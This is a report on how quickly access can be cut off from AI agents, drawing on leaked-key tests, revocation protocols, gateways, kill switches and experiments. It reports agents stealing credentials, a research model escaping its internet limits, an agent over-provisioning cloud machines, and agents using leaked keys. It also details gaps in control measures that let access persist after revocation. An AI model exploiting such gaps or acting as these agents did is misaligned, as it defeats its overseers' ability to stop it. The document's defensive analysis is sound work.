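Automatic cancellation has to be fast because thieves scan public code too. In March 2023, Hercz deliberately published an AWS key with almost no permissions on GitHub. AWS applied its quarantine 67 seconds after publication, and the first stranger tried the key at 80 seconds. AWS's warning email arrived at 116 seconds, too late to prevent that attempt on its own.

How soon someone tries a leaked key depends heavily on where it leaks. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the fastest times from a test by the security company Cybenari, which planted credentials in several public places:

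| Where the credential was | Fastest first use |
|---|---|
| npm | Under 60 seconds |
| PyPI | 119 seconds |
| GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes |
| A web server | 47 hours |
| Docker Hub, a registry of container images | 6.9 days |

A more recent test found a slightly longer delay before keys exposed on GitHub were used, though the keys became public in a different way. *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes 75 private repositories, each containing an AWS key, that Codatus made public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest use came after six minutes. The test's author, posting as peternovakdev, added that most first uses came at around eight minutes.

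Some people who try a leaked key don't intend to abuse it, so "time to first use" probably overstates how quickly abuse begins. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring site, published AWS keys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but one company triggered almost all of them. Time to first use is still the safer figure for issuers to plan around, since they can't tell in advance who will try a key first. According to ramimac.me, GitHub helps issuers by slightly delaying the public feed of new activity that attackers monitor, so that its own scanner can look first.

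These tests suggest that an issuer can usually disable a key leaked on GitHub before an attacker uses it, if it acts within a minute or so. But the tests were small, and those that measured the issuer's response all used AWS keys. In its 2021 announcement, GitHub said that the whole process, including disabling the key, takes "just a few seconds", but gave no measurements for individual partners.

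### How many keys leak, and how many still work

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, which it calls a 34 per cent rise on 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that GitGuardian's figures are a vendor's measurement, not a census, and that they vary with what its detectors cover and how it removes duplicates. The paper gives GitGuardian's earlier total for 2024 as 23.8 million, but GitGuardian's 2026 chart shows about 21 million for that year. Against the earlier total, the rise would be about a fifth. GitHub's own count for 2024 was more than 39 million.

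Keys for AI services made up 1.28 million of GitGuardian's 2025 total, 81 per cent more than the year before. Part of that increase may come from the many new detectors for AI services that GitGuardian added that year.

Most keys that are not cancelled soon after they leak remain usable for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested keys that it had confirmed as working when they leaked in 2022, and 64 per cent still worked. The share was 66 per cent for keys leaked in 2023, 70 per cent for 2024 and 77 per cent for 2025.

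The sample behind these percentages leans towards keys whose issuers only send warnings or never hear about the leak, so the percentages are not the partnerships' failure rate. GitGuardian starts with keys it has confirmed as working, and a key that OpenAI or Anthropic cancels within seconds has probably stopped working before GitGuardian can test it.

Truffle Security tested leaked AWS keys in August 2026 and found that 88 per cent still worked, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. The sample was 10,616 keys that had surfaced since August 2022 (Hill, 2026, *Leaked AWS keys*). Some of the working keys may be under quarantine, because a quarantined key still passes a login test. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account, which suggests that owners do not act promptly on AWS's warnings.

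In an academic study, Demir and colleagues tested what happens when someone warns only the owner of a leaked key. The keys they found had been on public websites for an average of 12 months. They emailed the sites responsible and reached 71 per cent of them. Within 14 days, owners had removed half of the exposed keys from their pages, but the number of keys that still worked had fallen by only 26 per cent, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. Many owners apparently thought deleting the key from the page was enough, although anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

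An email from an issuer may get more attention than one from unknown researchers. Even so, the gap between a few seconds and several months is the best argument for letting the issuer cancel a leaked key first and explain afterwards.

### Leaks that the partnerships miss

GitHub's reports to issuers cover public content on GitHub and npm. When a key is in a private repository, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who uploaded the key, but only if the administrators have turned scanning on. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. It also found that 28 per cent of the leaks it recorded inside companies appeared only in places such as Slack messages and support tickets. An agent given access to a company's code and chat can read all of these secrets.

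The study by Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working credentials on ordinary websites, most of them in JavaScript files. Software tools often generate those files when a developer publishes the site, so a scan of the original code would not find the key. Of the working credentials, 181 were for OpenAI, even though OpenAI says it disables keys it detects on the public internet.

Data sets collected from the web preserve old leaks and spread them. Ayrey scanned every public data set on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different working credentials, including 742 OpenAI keys and 26 Anthropic keys. Someone had pasted one of the keys, for the blockchain service Infura, into a ChatGPT conversation. A collection of chat logs included the conversation, and the key ended up in 1,131 data sets. Deleting it from one would leave it in 1,130 others, but Infura could make every copy useless by revoking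 the key. Ayrey asks issuers to accept reports in bulk, because Truffle Security cannot email more than 200,000 owners one at a time.

GitHub's partnership also does not cover outside paste sites, such as the archive where OpenAI's agents found the Organization 1 login. It does cover Gist, GitHub's own service for sharing snippets of text.

A scanner may find a leaked secret but be unable to identify whom to notify. About 45 per cent of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 had no format that tied them to a particular service. They included passwords, private keys and tokens companies had designed for their own use. GitGuardian and Google tried to trace a million leaked private keys through public records of website certificates, but could match only 4.5 per cent to a certificate. The records did not show whom to warn about the rest.

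Secret scanning also cannot find credentials that a thief takes from a private system and never publishes. The agents behind the theft that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 posted the credentials they took on a message board inside OpenAI's network, where no public scanner could see them. GitGuardian studied a similar set of stolen secrets from Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through npm packages and searched infected machines for secrets. The program had found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian tested them. An issuer can cancel keys like these only if it notices the misuse itself or someone who knows about the theft tells it.

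## How quickly does access end once one provider revokes it?

An issuer revokes a credential by changing its own records, but the credential stops working completely only when every server that accepts it acts on the change. This delay is the last of the five stages of cut-off time, and it can range from less than a second to the credential's full remaining lifetime. Responders can do little to shorten it during an emergency, because it mostly depends on how the provider built its systems.

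### Why a revoked credential can still work

Self-contained tokens can cause the longest delays, because services check them without contacting the issuer. Suppose an issuer gives an agent a one-hour token at 10:00 and revokes the agent's access at 10:05. A service that checks tokens this way will accept the token until 11:00. If the agent renews each token as it expires, a revocation at a random moment leaves the agent with access for half the token's lifetime on average, and the full lifetime at most. The average is half an hour for one-hour tokens and six hours for 12-hour tokens.

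Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, warns customers that disabling an agent in Okta only stops it from obtaining new tokens. The tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless an administrator explicitly revokes them. Even then, a service that never checks tokens with the issuer will not detect the revocation.

Caches cause shorter delays. A service that does check credentials with the issuer may store the result and reuse it for a while. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for stopping jobs on its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the delay to a cache in the step that authorises each request to the model, and says OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Even though OpenAI runs the whole system and built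 it for emergencies, a stopped job can still get answers from the model for about half a minute.

Large cloud hosts have a further delay because they keep copies of their access records on many servers. A deleted key can still work briefly on servers that have not yet received the change, so one failed attempt to use it doesn't show that every server will reject it. The agent may also create another key during this delay, so responders need to list the account's credentials again once the deletion has reached every server.

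A service could avoid most of these delays by checking with the issuer at every request, but if the issuer's system failed, the service would have to refuse everyone or risk accepting revoked credentials. OpenAI chose to refuse, so if Control Room goes down, the models stop answering the research jobs connected to it. A research laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a payments company, whose customers would all lose service at once.

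### Delays by type of credential

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) measured how quickly a service that checks every request can cut off a client. The test ran on one rented Google Cloud machine, where every request to a mock records service had to pass through a program called a gateway. An attacking program that held a valid token logged in to a honeypot, a fake server that no legitimate user has reason to touch, and the honeypot alerted the gateway.

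The gateway blocked the attacker 13 milliseconds after the honeypot logged the login. It then refused the attacker's next request, even though the token was still valid. At most 303 milliseconds passed between the start of the login and that refusal. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The delay was measured only once, and a single gateway has no distant copies to update.

The best measurements on a real cloud host come from the AWS keys that Hercz and ramimac.me deliberately leaked. The measured times include finding the key and deciding what to do. They end when AWS attached its restrictions, though some servers may have started enforcing them slightly later.

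Cloud hosts also issue temporary credentials, which let a program act under an account for a limited time. Google Cloud's guidance on suspicious activity in AI systems advises administrators to disable a compromised account and its keys. It also advises removing permission to generate access tokens from anyone who does not need it. This stops those users from generating new tokens but does not by itself cancel existing ones. The guidance gives no times for any of these steps.

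| What the provider revokes | How long access can last afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Restricted 22 and 67 seconds after a leak, including the time to find it | Tests by ramimac.me and Hercz |
| Access token that services check themselves | Until it expires | Lodderstedt and colleagues |
| Refresh token | No new access tokens, but existing ones may work until they expire | Lodderstedt and colleagues |
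| Temporary cloud credential | No time given; the administrator disables the account behind it | Google Cloud |
| Client that a gateway checks at every request | At most 303 milliseconds, including detection | One test by Ghifiardi |
| A research job's access to an OpenAI model | At most 35 seconds | OpenAI |

These figures are not strictly comparable, since some include detection time and others start from the decision to revoke. But the differences are large enough to matter. A new one-hour token that nobody can revoke gives an agent access for about 100 times as long as OpenAI's 35 seconds.

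### Checking that every gateway has cut access

An issuer may believe that a revocation has worked when it hasn't. Agents often reach files, databases and other tools through several gateways, each of which stores a copy of what the agent may do. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
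- C1: The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
- C2: The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
- C3: The receiving system verifies the notice and stores it.
- C4: Every gateway installs the block and confirms that it has done so.
- C5: No forbidden action takes effect through any gateway during a fixed observation period.

Their definition of completion leaves out the middle stages. For a permission *p* and an observation period *W*, revocation is complete when C0(*p*) holds and, for every gateway *g* that might accept the permission, C4(*g*, *p*) and C5(*g*, *p*, *W*) hold.

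Liu and colleagues prove that records ending at C3 cannot establish completion. They compare two cases in which the receiver stores the same notice. In one, every gateway then blocks the agent. In the other, the notice never reaches one gateway, and the agent uses that gateway to change a file. The records up to C3 are identical, so no rule based only on them can distinguish the cases.

Researchers showed on 16 rented AWS machines that access can continue after a receiver acknowledges a revocation. A login server sent revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, but its gateways never got them. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, the 112 that went through those four gateways all succeeded, creating real files and database entries.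 The other 113 failed. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a full repeat on newly set up machines. Once the researchers restored the link, every call failed.

The failure rate was about 50 per cent because the researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to the gateways they planned to cut off, so the rate does not estimate how often real revocations fail.

A second experiment used an agent that chose its own actions. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, and worked through ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across all the runs, all of which failed. When the notice was stored but not passed on, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. A more capable agent might have done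 more with the same access.

This definition of completion also has limits. It covers only the gateways on the provider's list, so it would miss a forgotten one. It also cannot ensure that a disconnected gateway applies the revocation because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, no protocol can deliver a message to an unreachable machine. This is an argument for permissions that expire unless the issuer renews them.

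### Machines that keep running

Machines that an agent has already rented keep running after its cloud key is revoked, because the host checks the key only when asked to start a machine. If the agent's own program is on one of these machines, it can keep calling a model and using its other keys. The machine may also have its own credentials, because cloud hosts let customers attach an account to a machine for its programs to use.

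The host or the customer therefore has to stop the machines separately. Google Cloud advises administrators to look for unfamiliar running agents, sessions and accounts, and to delete anything an unauthorised account created. Deleting the running copy of an agent on Google's own agent-hosting service also removes the agent's identity. With ordinary rented machines, disabling the credentials first usually makes sense, because an agent with a working key can replace each machine that responders shut down.

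Finding all the machines an agent has started can be difficult. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an agent whose operator gave it full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan a hobbyist network. The agent started five large machines and several supporting services, then ran its set-up template repeatedly, which created more copies of everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30 (later reduced to $1,894). Deleting the agent's key at that point would have left every copy running, at an average cost of roughly $270 an hour.

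AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours out of date, but its activity log records the start of a machine within minutes. Responders should therefore use the log to list what to shut down. They should also save the log before deleting anything, as Google Cloud advises.

### Sub-agents and queued work

An agent can also leave behind work that needs neither its credential nor its machine. Suppose an agent orders a payment for midnight, and the payment service checks the agent's token only when it accepts the order. Revoking the token at ten o'clock will not stop the payment, and cancelling the task may not stop it either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that two common protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which lets agents pass tasks to one another), treat cancellation as a request and do not guarantee that the underlying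 work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang define when an agent's authority has ended. They trace everything the agent and its sub-agents may do back to an original grant, the root. Authority has ended when no service can accept another action that relies on that grant, and every relevant action that services accepted before they blocked the grant has been accounted for. They call this state "quiescence". Programs may still be running when it is reached, and reaching it does not undo actions that have already taken effect.

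Their procedure for reaching it has four steps:

1. The issuer retires the grant, so that nobody can create new permissions from it.
2. Each service installs a block at the point where an action would take effect. In the payment example, this is where the money leaves the account.
3. Each service lists the tasks, messages, timers and reservations that depend on the grant, and closes or accounts for each one.
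4. A coordinator compares the services' signed reports and checks that every message one service sent appears in another's records.

The fourth step catches work in transit. One service may accurately report an empty queue just before sending a message, and another just before receiving it, so the message can still cause an action after both reports.

A sub-agent shared by two customers needs more care when only the first customer's grant has ended. Deleting it would interrupt the second customer's work, but leaving it running might let it keep using the first customer's authority. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, it can continue only once the records show that its remaining work depends entirely on the second customer's grant.

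The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service does not respond, or cannot show what work it still holds, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits. This prevents a provider from treating a missing response as success, but it also means that one such service can prevent a verdict of "quiescent".

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 scenarios and got the expected result in all of them. When they only cancelled the task, or only retired the grant, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. When they also installed the block at the point of action, the service rejected the scheduled action, even after a restart. The tests used no real provider, so they check the logic of the procedure but not how well existing services would carry it out.

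### Bait credentials

A provider can automate revocation by choosing a trigger in advance. One option is a bait credential, a fake key left where an intruder is likely to look, which identifies whoever uses it. In a trial on November 14, 2026, Ghifiardi set five attacking agents and one legitimate agent to work on the mock records service. The gateway served the bait from a debugging page that had previously leaked a real key. Three attackers used the fake key, and the gateway blocked them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. All 58 of their later requests failed, while the other agents kept their access.

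The gateway blocked each agent the first time it tried the bait, so those times mostly reflect how long the agents took to try it. They are closer to detection times than to revocation delays.

In a separate trial, the gateway blocked a legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used the apparently leaked key from the debugging page. Bait relies on the assumption that honest users have no reason to touch it, but this agent did so during an ordinary task. Ghifiardi recommends responding to bait with narrow, reversible blocks, like the 15-minute block in these trials, which limit the harm from a false revocation.

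The bait prevented no thefts beyond those that ordinary security already prevented. In a larger comparison with 20 sessions per condition, an agent stole the protected records in every session when the page leaked a real key, and in none after Ghifiardi removed the leak, with or without bait. The bait did let the gateway identify and block the agent in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier test, an agent ignored bait placed elsewhere on the service because it had already found a real key.

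These results come from one mock service and two small models, of 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters. In the trial with the 39- to 59-second blocks, the agents also kept requesting the records from an address that did not exist, so their own mistakes contributed at least as much as the bait to their failure to steal anything. The trials show that alerts can trigger quick, targeted blocks, but provide little evidence about how an agent as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face would respond to bait.

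### Emergency controls

An administrator has to operate Okta's "kill switch" by hand, disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. Nothing the agent does will trigger this automatically, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

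According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, administrators once had to cut off all of a user's credentials together, but can now choose one type, such as personal access tokens or SSH keys, for one user or a whole company. They can delete the credentials of accounts that the company manages. They can also withdraw a credential's access to the company without deleting it.

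This lets a company cancel the tokens an agent was using while its developers' other logins keep working. Cancelling only the tokens is risky, though, because any SSH keys the agent created with them will remain valid. GitHub logs each action and emails the affected users. The log entry is evidence of what Liu and colleagues call C0, meaning that the issuer has recorded the revocation. It is not evidence that every server has enforced it.

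Salesforce's MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells a control that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft says the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it.

OpenAI has set a time limit for deciding whether to halt an activity, as well as for the halt itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its monitoring system pages three teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, before this rule existed, OpenAI's responders let a suspicious run continue.

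OpenAI allows 30 minutes for the decision stage and 35 seconds for a halt to take effect. It also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If every step took the full time allowed, the job would stop after about an hour, and the halt would account for only 1 per cent of that. Making the halt instantaneous would therefore help much less than speeding up the alert or the decision.

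On September 20, a research model got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, responders missed the deadline by about two hours.

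OpenAI listed the 35-second halt among the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that training now takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Control Room works by refusing a job's next request to the model, so it does not affect keys the agent has taken or programs it has started elsewhere. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services have separate emergency arrangements.

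## How can one provider tell another to cut off access?

A warning about a misbehaving agent has to identify the agent or its account in a way the receiving provider recognises, whereas a secret-scanning report contains the leaked key itself.

Several protocols can carry such requests and warnings, ranging in scope from one that cancels a single token to one that can notify any company that has agreed to receive its messages.

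### Cancelling one token

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued its standard for OAuth token revocation in 2013. A program sends one of its own tokens to the issuer to be cancelled. The issuer checks the program's identity and that it issued the token to that program. If either check fails, it refuses; otherwise, it cancels the token. If the token is a refresh token, the issuer should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant, if its systems can do so.

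Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the protocol for events such as logging out or uninstalling an app, and say it is not generally meant to counter token theft. The firm that runs a hijacked agent can use the protocol if it has copies of the agent's tokens. Another provider cannot use it, even with a token it has found, because the issuer accepts the request only from the program to which it issued the token.

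### Cancelling everything a user or customer holds

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside party to ask a token issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. The sender would usually be a security tool or an identity provider, a company such as Okta that confirms users' identities for other services. The sender doesn't need to have seen any tokens. It identifies the user by email address, the issuer's own account number, or the identity provider's identifier.

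The request carries a signed statement that gives the sender, the exact address it is meant for and an expiry time, preferably no more than five minutes away. The statement also includes a unique number so that nobody can reuse a copy. The issuer can check the signature with the same public keys it already uses to verify logins from that identity provider. It must then cancel all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It should also cancel existing access tokens, but the draft allows for issuers that can't.

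If an agent works through an employee's account, this request also logs the employee out. An attacker who stole the credential used to send these requests could log out a whole company. Parecki therefore recommends letting each sender cut off only the users it is responsible for.

The proposal has no formal standing. The IETF lists Parecki's draft as expired and archived since August 2026.

*OpenID Provider Commands 1.0* (Hardt and McGuinness, 2025) gives identity providers a wider choice of actions. With `invalidate`, an identity provider tells a service to end all of an account's sessions and revoke its tokens and any access it has granted to other applications. `suspend` does the same and also blocks the account until the identity provider sends `reactivate`. Other commands apply to every account in a customer organisation, so one message can suspend them all.

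The identity provider signs each command, again with its login keys, and should set it to expire within two minutes. The service replies with the account's new state. If the command covers a whole organisation, the service lists each account and gives a total, so the identity provider can check that none is missing.

A service that adopts the protocol is required to support only one command, `metadata`, and it replies to that command with a list of the others it supports. An identity provider can therefore find out before an emergency which services will suspend an account on request. The protocol was still a draft in September 2025.

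Both proposals depend on an existing login arrangement. If an employee used a separate password to open the agent's account at a service, the firm's identity provider may have no record of the account.

### Shared Signals

The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2025) has a wider reach, because the sender doesn't have to be an identity provider. Any two companies can set up a stream, a standing connection over which one sends the other security event messages. These are signed, machine-readable notices that an account, session or credential should no longer be trusted. A message can be about a person, device, customer organisation or "robotic" user, and so about an agent.

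The framework has two main sets of events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers the account as a whole, such as when its credentials are compromised or the provider disables it.

In an example from an early CAEP draft by Cappalli, an identity provider reports that it has revoked a user's session on one device. The table describes a message of this kind.

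| Field | What it contains | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The sender's identifier | Find the sender's public keys and check the signature |
| `aud` | The intended receiver | Reject a message meant for another company |
| `iat` | When the sender created the message | Notice a late delivery |
| `jti` | A unique number for the message | Ignore duplicates |
| `sub_id` | The user, device and customer organisation | Find the matching account and sessions |
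| Event type | "Session revoked" | Choose a response |
| `event_timestamp` | When the session was revoked | Review what the account has done since |
| `initiating_entity` | "policy", meaning that an automatic rule triggered it | Tell it apart from an administrator's decision |
| `reason_admin` | "Policy Violation: C076E822" | Record it in the log |
| `reason_user` | "This device is no longer compliant", in English and Italian | Show it to the user |

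An earlier version of the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2023) requires the sender's identifier to be identical to the one in the stream's settings. A valid signature proves who sent the message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the sender is right. The reason given to administrators in the example is a code that probably means nothing outside the sender's company, so a receiver that wanted to know what an agent had done would have to ask the sender.

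Receivers also don't have to act. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) says that receivers "can attenuate access" in response to events. A white paper by SGNL, a security company whose chief technology officer co-wrote the profile, says that each service can set its own policy for using the information. After a password change, for instance, one service might require a new login and another might do nothing.

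| Protocol | What the sender identifies | Must the receiver act? | What a successful reply means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token revocation | One of its own tokens | Yes, for refresh tokens | The issuer has cancelled the token, or it was already invalid |
| Global Token Revocation | One user | Yes, for refresh tokens | Cancellation has begun |
| OpenID Provider Commands | An account or a customer organisation | Only on commands it supports | The account is in the state the reply gives |
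| Shared Signals | A user, agent, device or organisation | No | The message has arrived |

These rules apply only to companies that have adopted the protocol. Parecki suggests combining two of the protocols, with the issuer optionally sending a "session revoked" message back to the requester once it has cancelled everything.

A Shared Signals sender can push messages to the receiver or hold them until the receiver collects them. Liu and colleagues tested both methods with Keycloak, an open-source login server that has an experimental Shared Signals sender. When the receiver had to collect the message, its gateway kept allowing the revoked access until it did, then refused all 225 test calls. The interval between collections therefore adds to the time it takes to cut off access.

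A receiver also can't use collection to recover a pushed message that it loses after acknowledging it. Keycloak counted an acknowledged message as delivered and no longer offered it for collection, even if the receiver had failed to pass it on to its gateways.

### Who uses Shared Signals

Members of the OpenID Foundation approved the Shared Signals Framework, CAEP and RISC as final specifications on September 2, 2025, so their text will not change. The OpenID Foundation (2025) named Apple, IBM and Okta among companies that had already adopted them. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes how the company's identity-management software sends session-revocation events when certain details of a user's record change. This adoption shows that the standard works for employee logins, but it is weak evidence that model developers, code hosts and cloud providers could already warn one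 another about an agent.

Two products can follow the framework and still fail to work together if they support different parts of it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for three events: revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules. It went out for public review in July 2026. In September the working group decided to revise it and restart the reviews, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The new reviews last 15 and 60 days, and a 14-day vote follows, so the profile could not become final before mid-December.

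### Publishing a list of revoked credentials

A provider that sends warnings has to know which services to warn. An issuer can avoid this problem by publishing a signed list of the credentials it has revoked, which any service that accepts its credentials can download. In one common design, each credential has a numbered place in a long string of zeros and ones, and a one means the issuer has revoked it. A list covering a million credentials takes only 125 kilobytes before compression.

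A service that checks a revocation list may be using an outdated copy. If it downloads the list every 15 minutes, a revoked credential can work for up to 15 minutes after the issuer updates the list. If the service can't reach the list and keeps using its old copy, the credential can keep working indefinitely.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking what people and agents may do, sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence based on what is at stake. A service might accept an hour-old revocation list for a routine review but require a new one before a payment. The age is harder to judge when the evidence has been copied repeatedly. In the agent network described in *OpenAgenet* (2026), a credential's status may pass through several systems and caches, so each answer should state where the status came from and when it was last observed.

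Liu and colleagues compared messages with published logs in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, where a hostile operator hid revocations from 20 per cent of the gateways. When gateways relied on checking a log, each accepted an average of 50.5 calls it should have refused. When the issuer pushed messages and gateways could also fetch missed ones through an independent channel, the average fell to 0.9, but this took about a third more messages. The simulation modelled designs rather than testing real products, but it suggests that a provider should push urgent revocations and keep a second route for those that don't arrive.

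### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

A third approach needs neither a message nor a list. The credential works only while someone keeps renewing it, so revoking it means ceasing to renew. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies this to agents that create sub-agents:

1. The parent agent gives each sub-agent a credential tied to the parent's own key.
2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short statement of the current time period, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents.
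3. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request it makes to a service.
4. The service checks the signatures with a stored copy of the parent's public key, and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is at most 30 seconds old.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and every sub-agent loses access. A sub-agent can keep working for at most *W* + *h* + *ε*, where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* is the largest difference between the two clocks. With the settings above and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. In a test with faster heartbeats, a sub-agent's own sub-agent kept access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit.

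Deochake also ran the scheme with five working agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds the test lasted. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent instructed to ignore all authentication errors and keep going tried ten more calls, all of which failed. The checks made the agents' tasks take 0.71 per cent longer.

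Deochake describes the result as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, which is correct if the OAuth token is newly issued, lasts one hour and can't be revoked. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is about 7.5-fold.

The 40-second limit also depends on several conditions. Every service must add the heartbeat check and have the parent's public key in advance. The clocks must roughly agree, since a service whose clock is 30 seconds behind accepts a sub-agent for up to 70 seconds. The parent's signing key must stay secret, because a thief could use it to produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator would then have to send every service a message to cut off access. The 40 seconds start only once someone has noticed the problem and stopped the parent.

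### The cost of frequent renewal

A service that stops receiving renewals cannot tell whether the issuer has revoked the agent or has merely gone offline. If it refuses the agent, an outage at the issuer also blocks legitimate agents. In Deochake's scheme, the parent acts as the issuer, and all its sub-agents freeze after at most 40 seconds without heartbeats. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work unless the operator adds safeguards.

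The table shows how a five-minute outage affects agents with credentials of different lifetimes, assuming that each agent renews its credential only when it expires and that expiry times are spread evenly.

| Lifetime | Longest access after revocation | Effect of a five-minute outage on honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | About 8 per cent stop, for 2.5 minutes on average |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Half stop, for 2.5 minutes on average |
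| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | All stop, for 2.5 minutes on average |
| 40 seconds | 40 seconds | All stop, for at least 4 minutes 20 seconds |

If agents renew one-hour tokens every half hour, they can keep working through an issuer outage shorter than 30 minutes. But the same margin lets an agent keep working for at least 30 minutes after the issuer stops renewing its credential. Deochake's optional grace period has the same effect, because every 10 seconds of tolerance gives a revoked agent 10 more seconds of access.

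Making outages rarer avoids this trade-off. In Deochake's simulation, when the network lost 10 per cent of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests. Sending each heartbeat by two independent routes reduced this to 0.01 per cent without letting revoked agents keep access for longer. But a real outage is much worse than random losses because it can block every heartbeat at once, and a second route then helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first.

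A provider could also give its most dangerous credentials the shortest lifetimes. An outage would then stop the most dangerous work first and leave the rest running.

### Choosing which sub-agents to cut off

Stopping a parent's heartbeats cuts off everything below it, including sub-agents that other companies also rely on. Suppose the software firm's agent and a customer's agent both authorise the same testing agent, which uses a reporting agent. If the firm withdraws its authorisation, the testing agent should keep working for the customer.

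Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access in such cases. They draw a graph *G* in which each arrow, or edge, is one agent's authorisation of another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, called a root. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have authority, withdrawing an edge *e* should cut off

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

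which is everyone who had authority before the withdrawal and has none after it. In the example *T* is empty, because the customer's authorisation still reaches both agents.

Simpler rules can cut off too many agents or too few. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In all 320 cases where an agent had a second valid authorisation, VERA kept the agent, but a rule that cuts off everything below the withdrawn edge removed it. A rule that stops at the company's own boundary missed agents at other companies in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached them.

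An emergency may require several withdrawals at once, and their effects have to be calculated together. If the firm and the customer both withdraw their authorisation, the testing agent should lose access. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately would not cut off any agent, because each calculation treats the other authorisation as still in place. In random test graphs, combining the results of separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21 per cent of cases.

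The calculation takes from 0.17 milliseconds for 200 agents to 2.15 milliseconds for 2,000. Checking the signed proof takes longer, from 46 to 464 milliseconds. These times can't be compared with Deochake's 40 seconds because they don't include delivering the notice to the service, which VERA leaves to other systems. VERA assumes that services already have the companies' public keys and that no company signs contradictory records.

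VERA covers what happens when one company withdraws from an arrangement. If the testing agent goes rogue, withdrawing only the firm's authorisation would leave it running for the customer. Responders would have to cancel every authorisation the agent holds, and could then use the same calculation to find which other agents depended on it.

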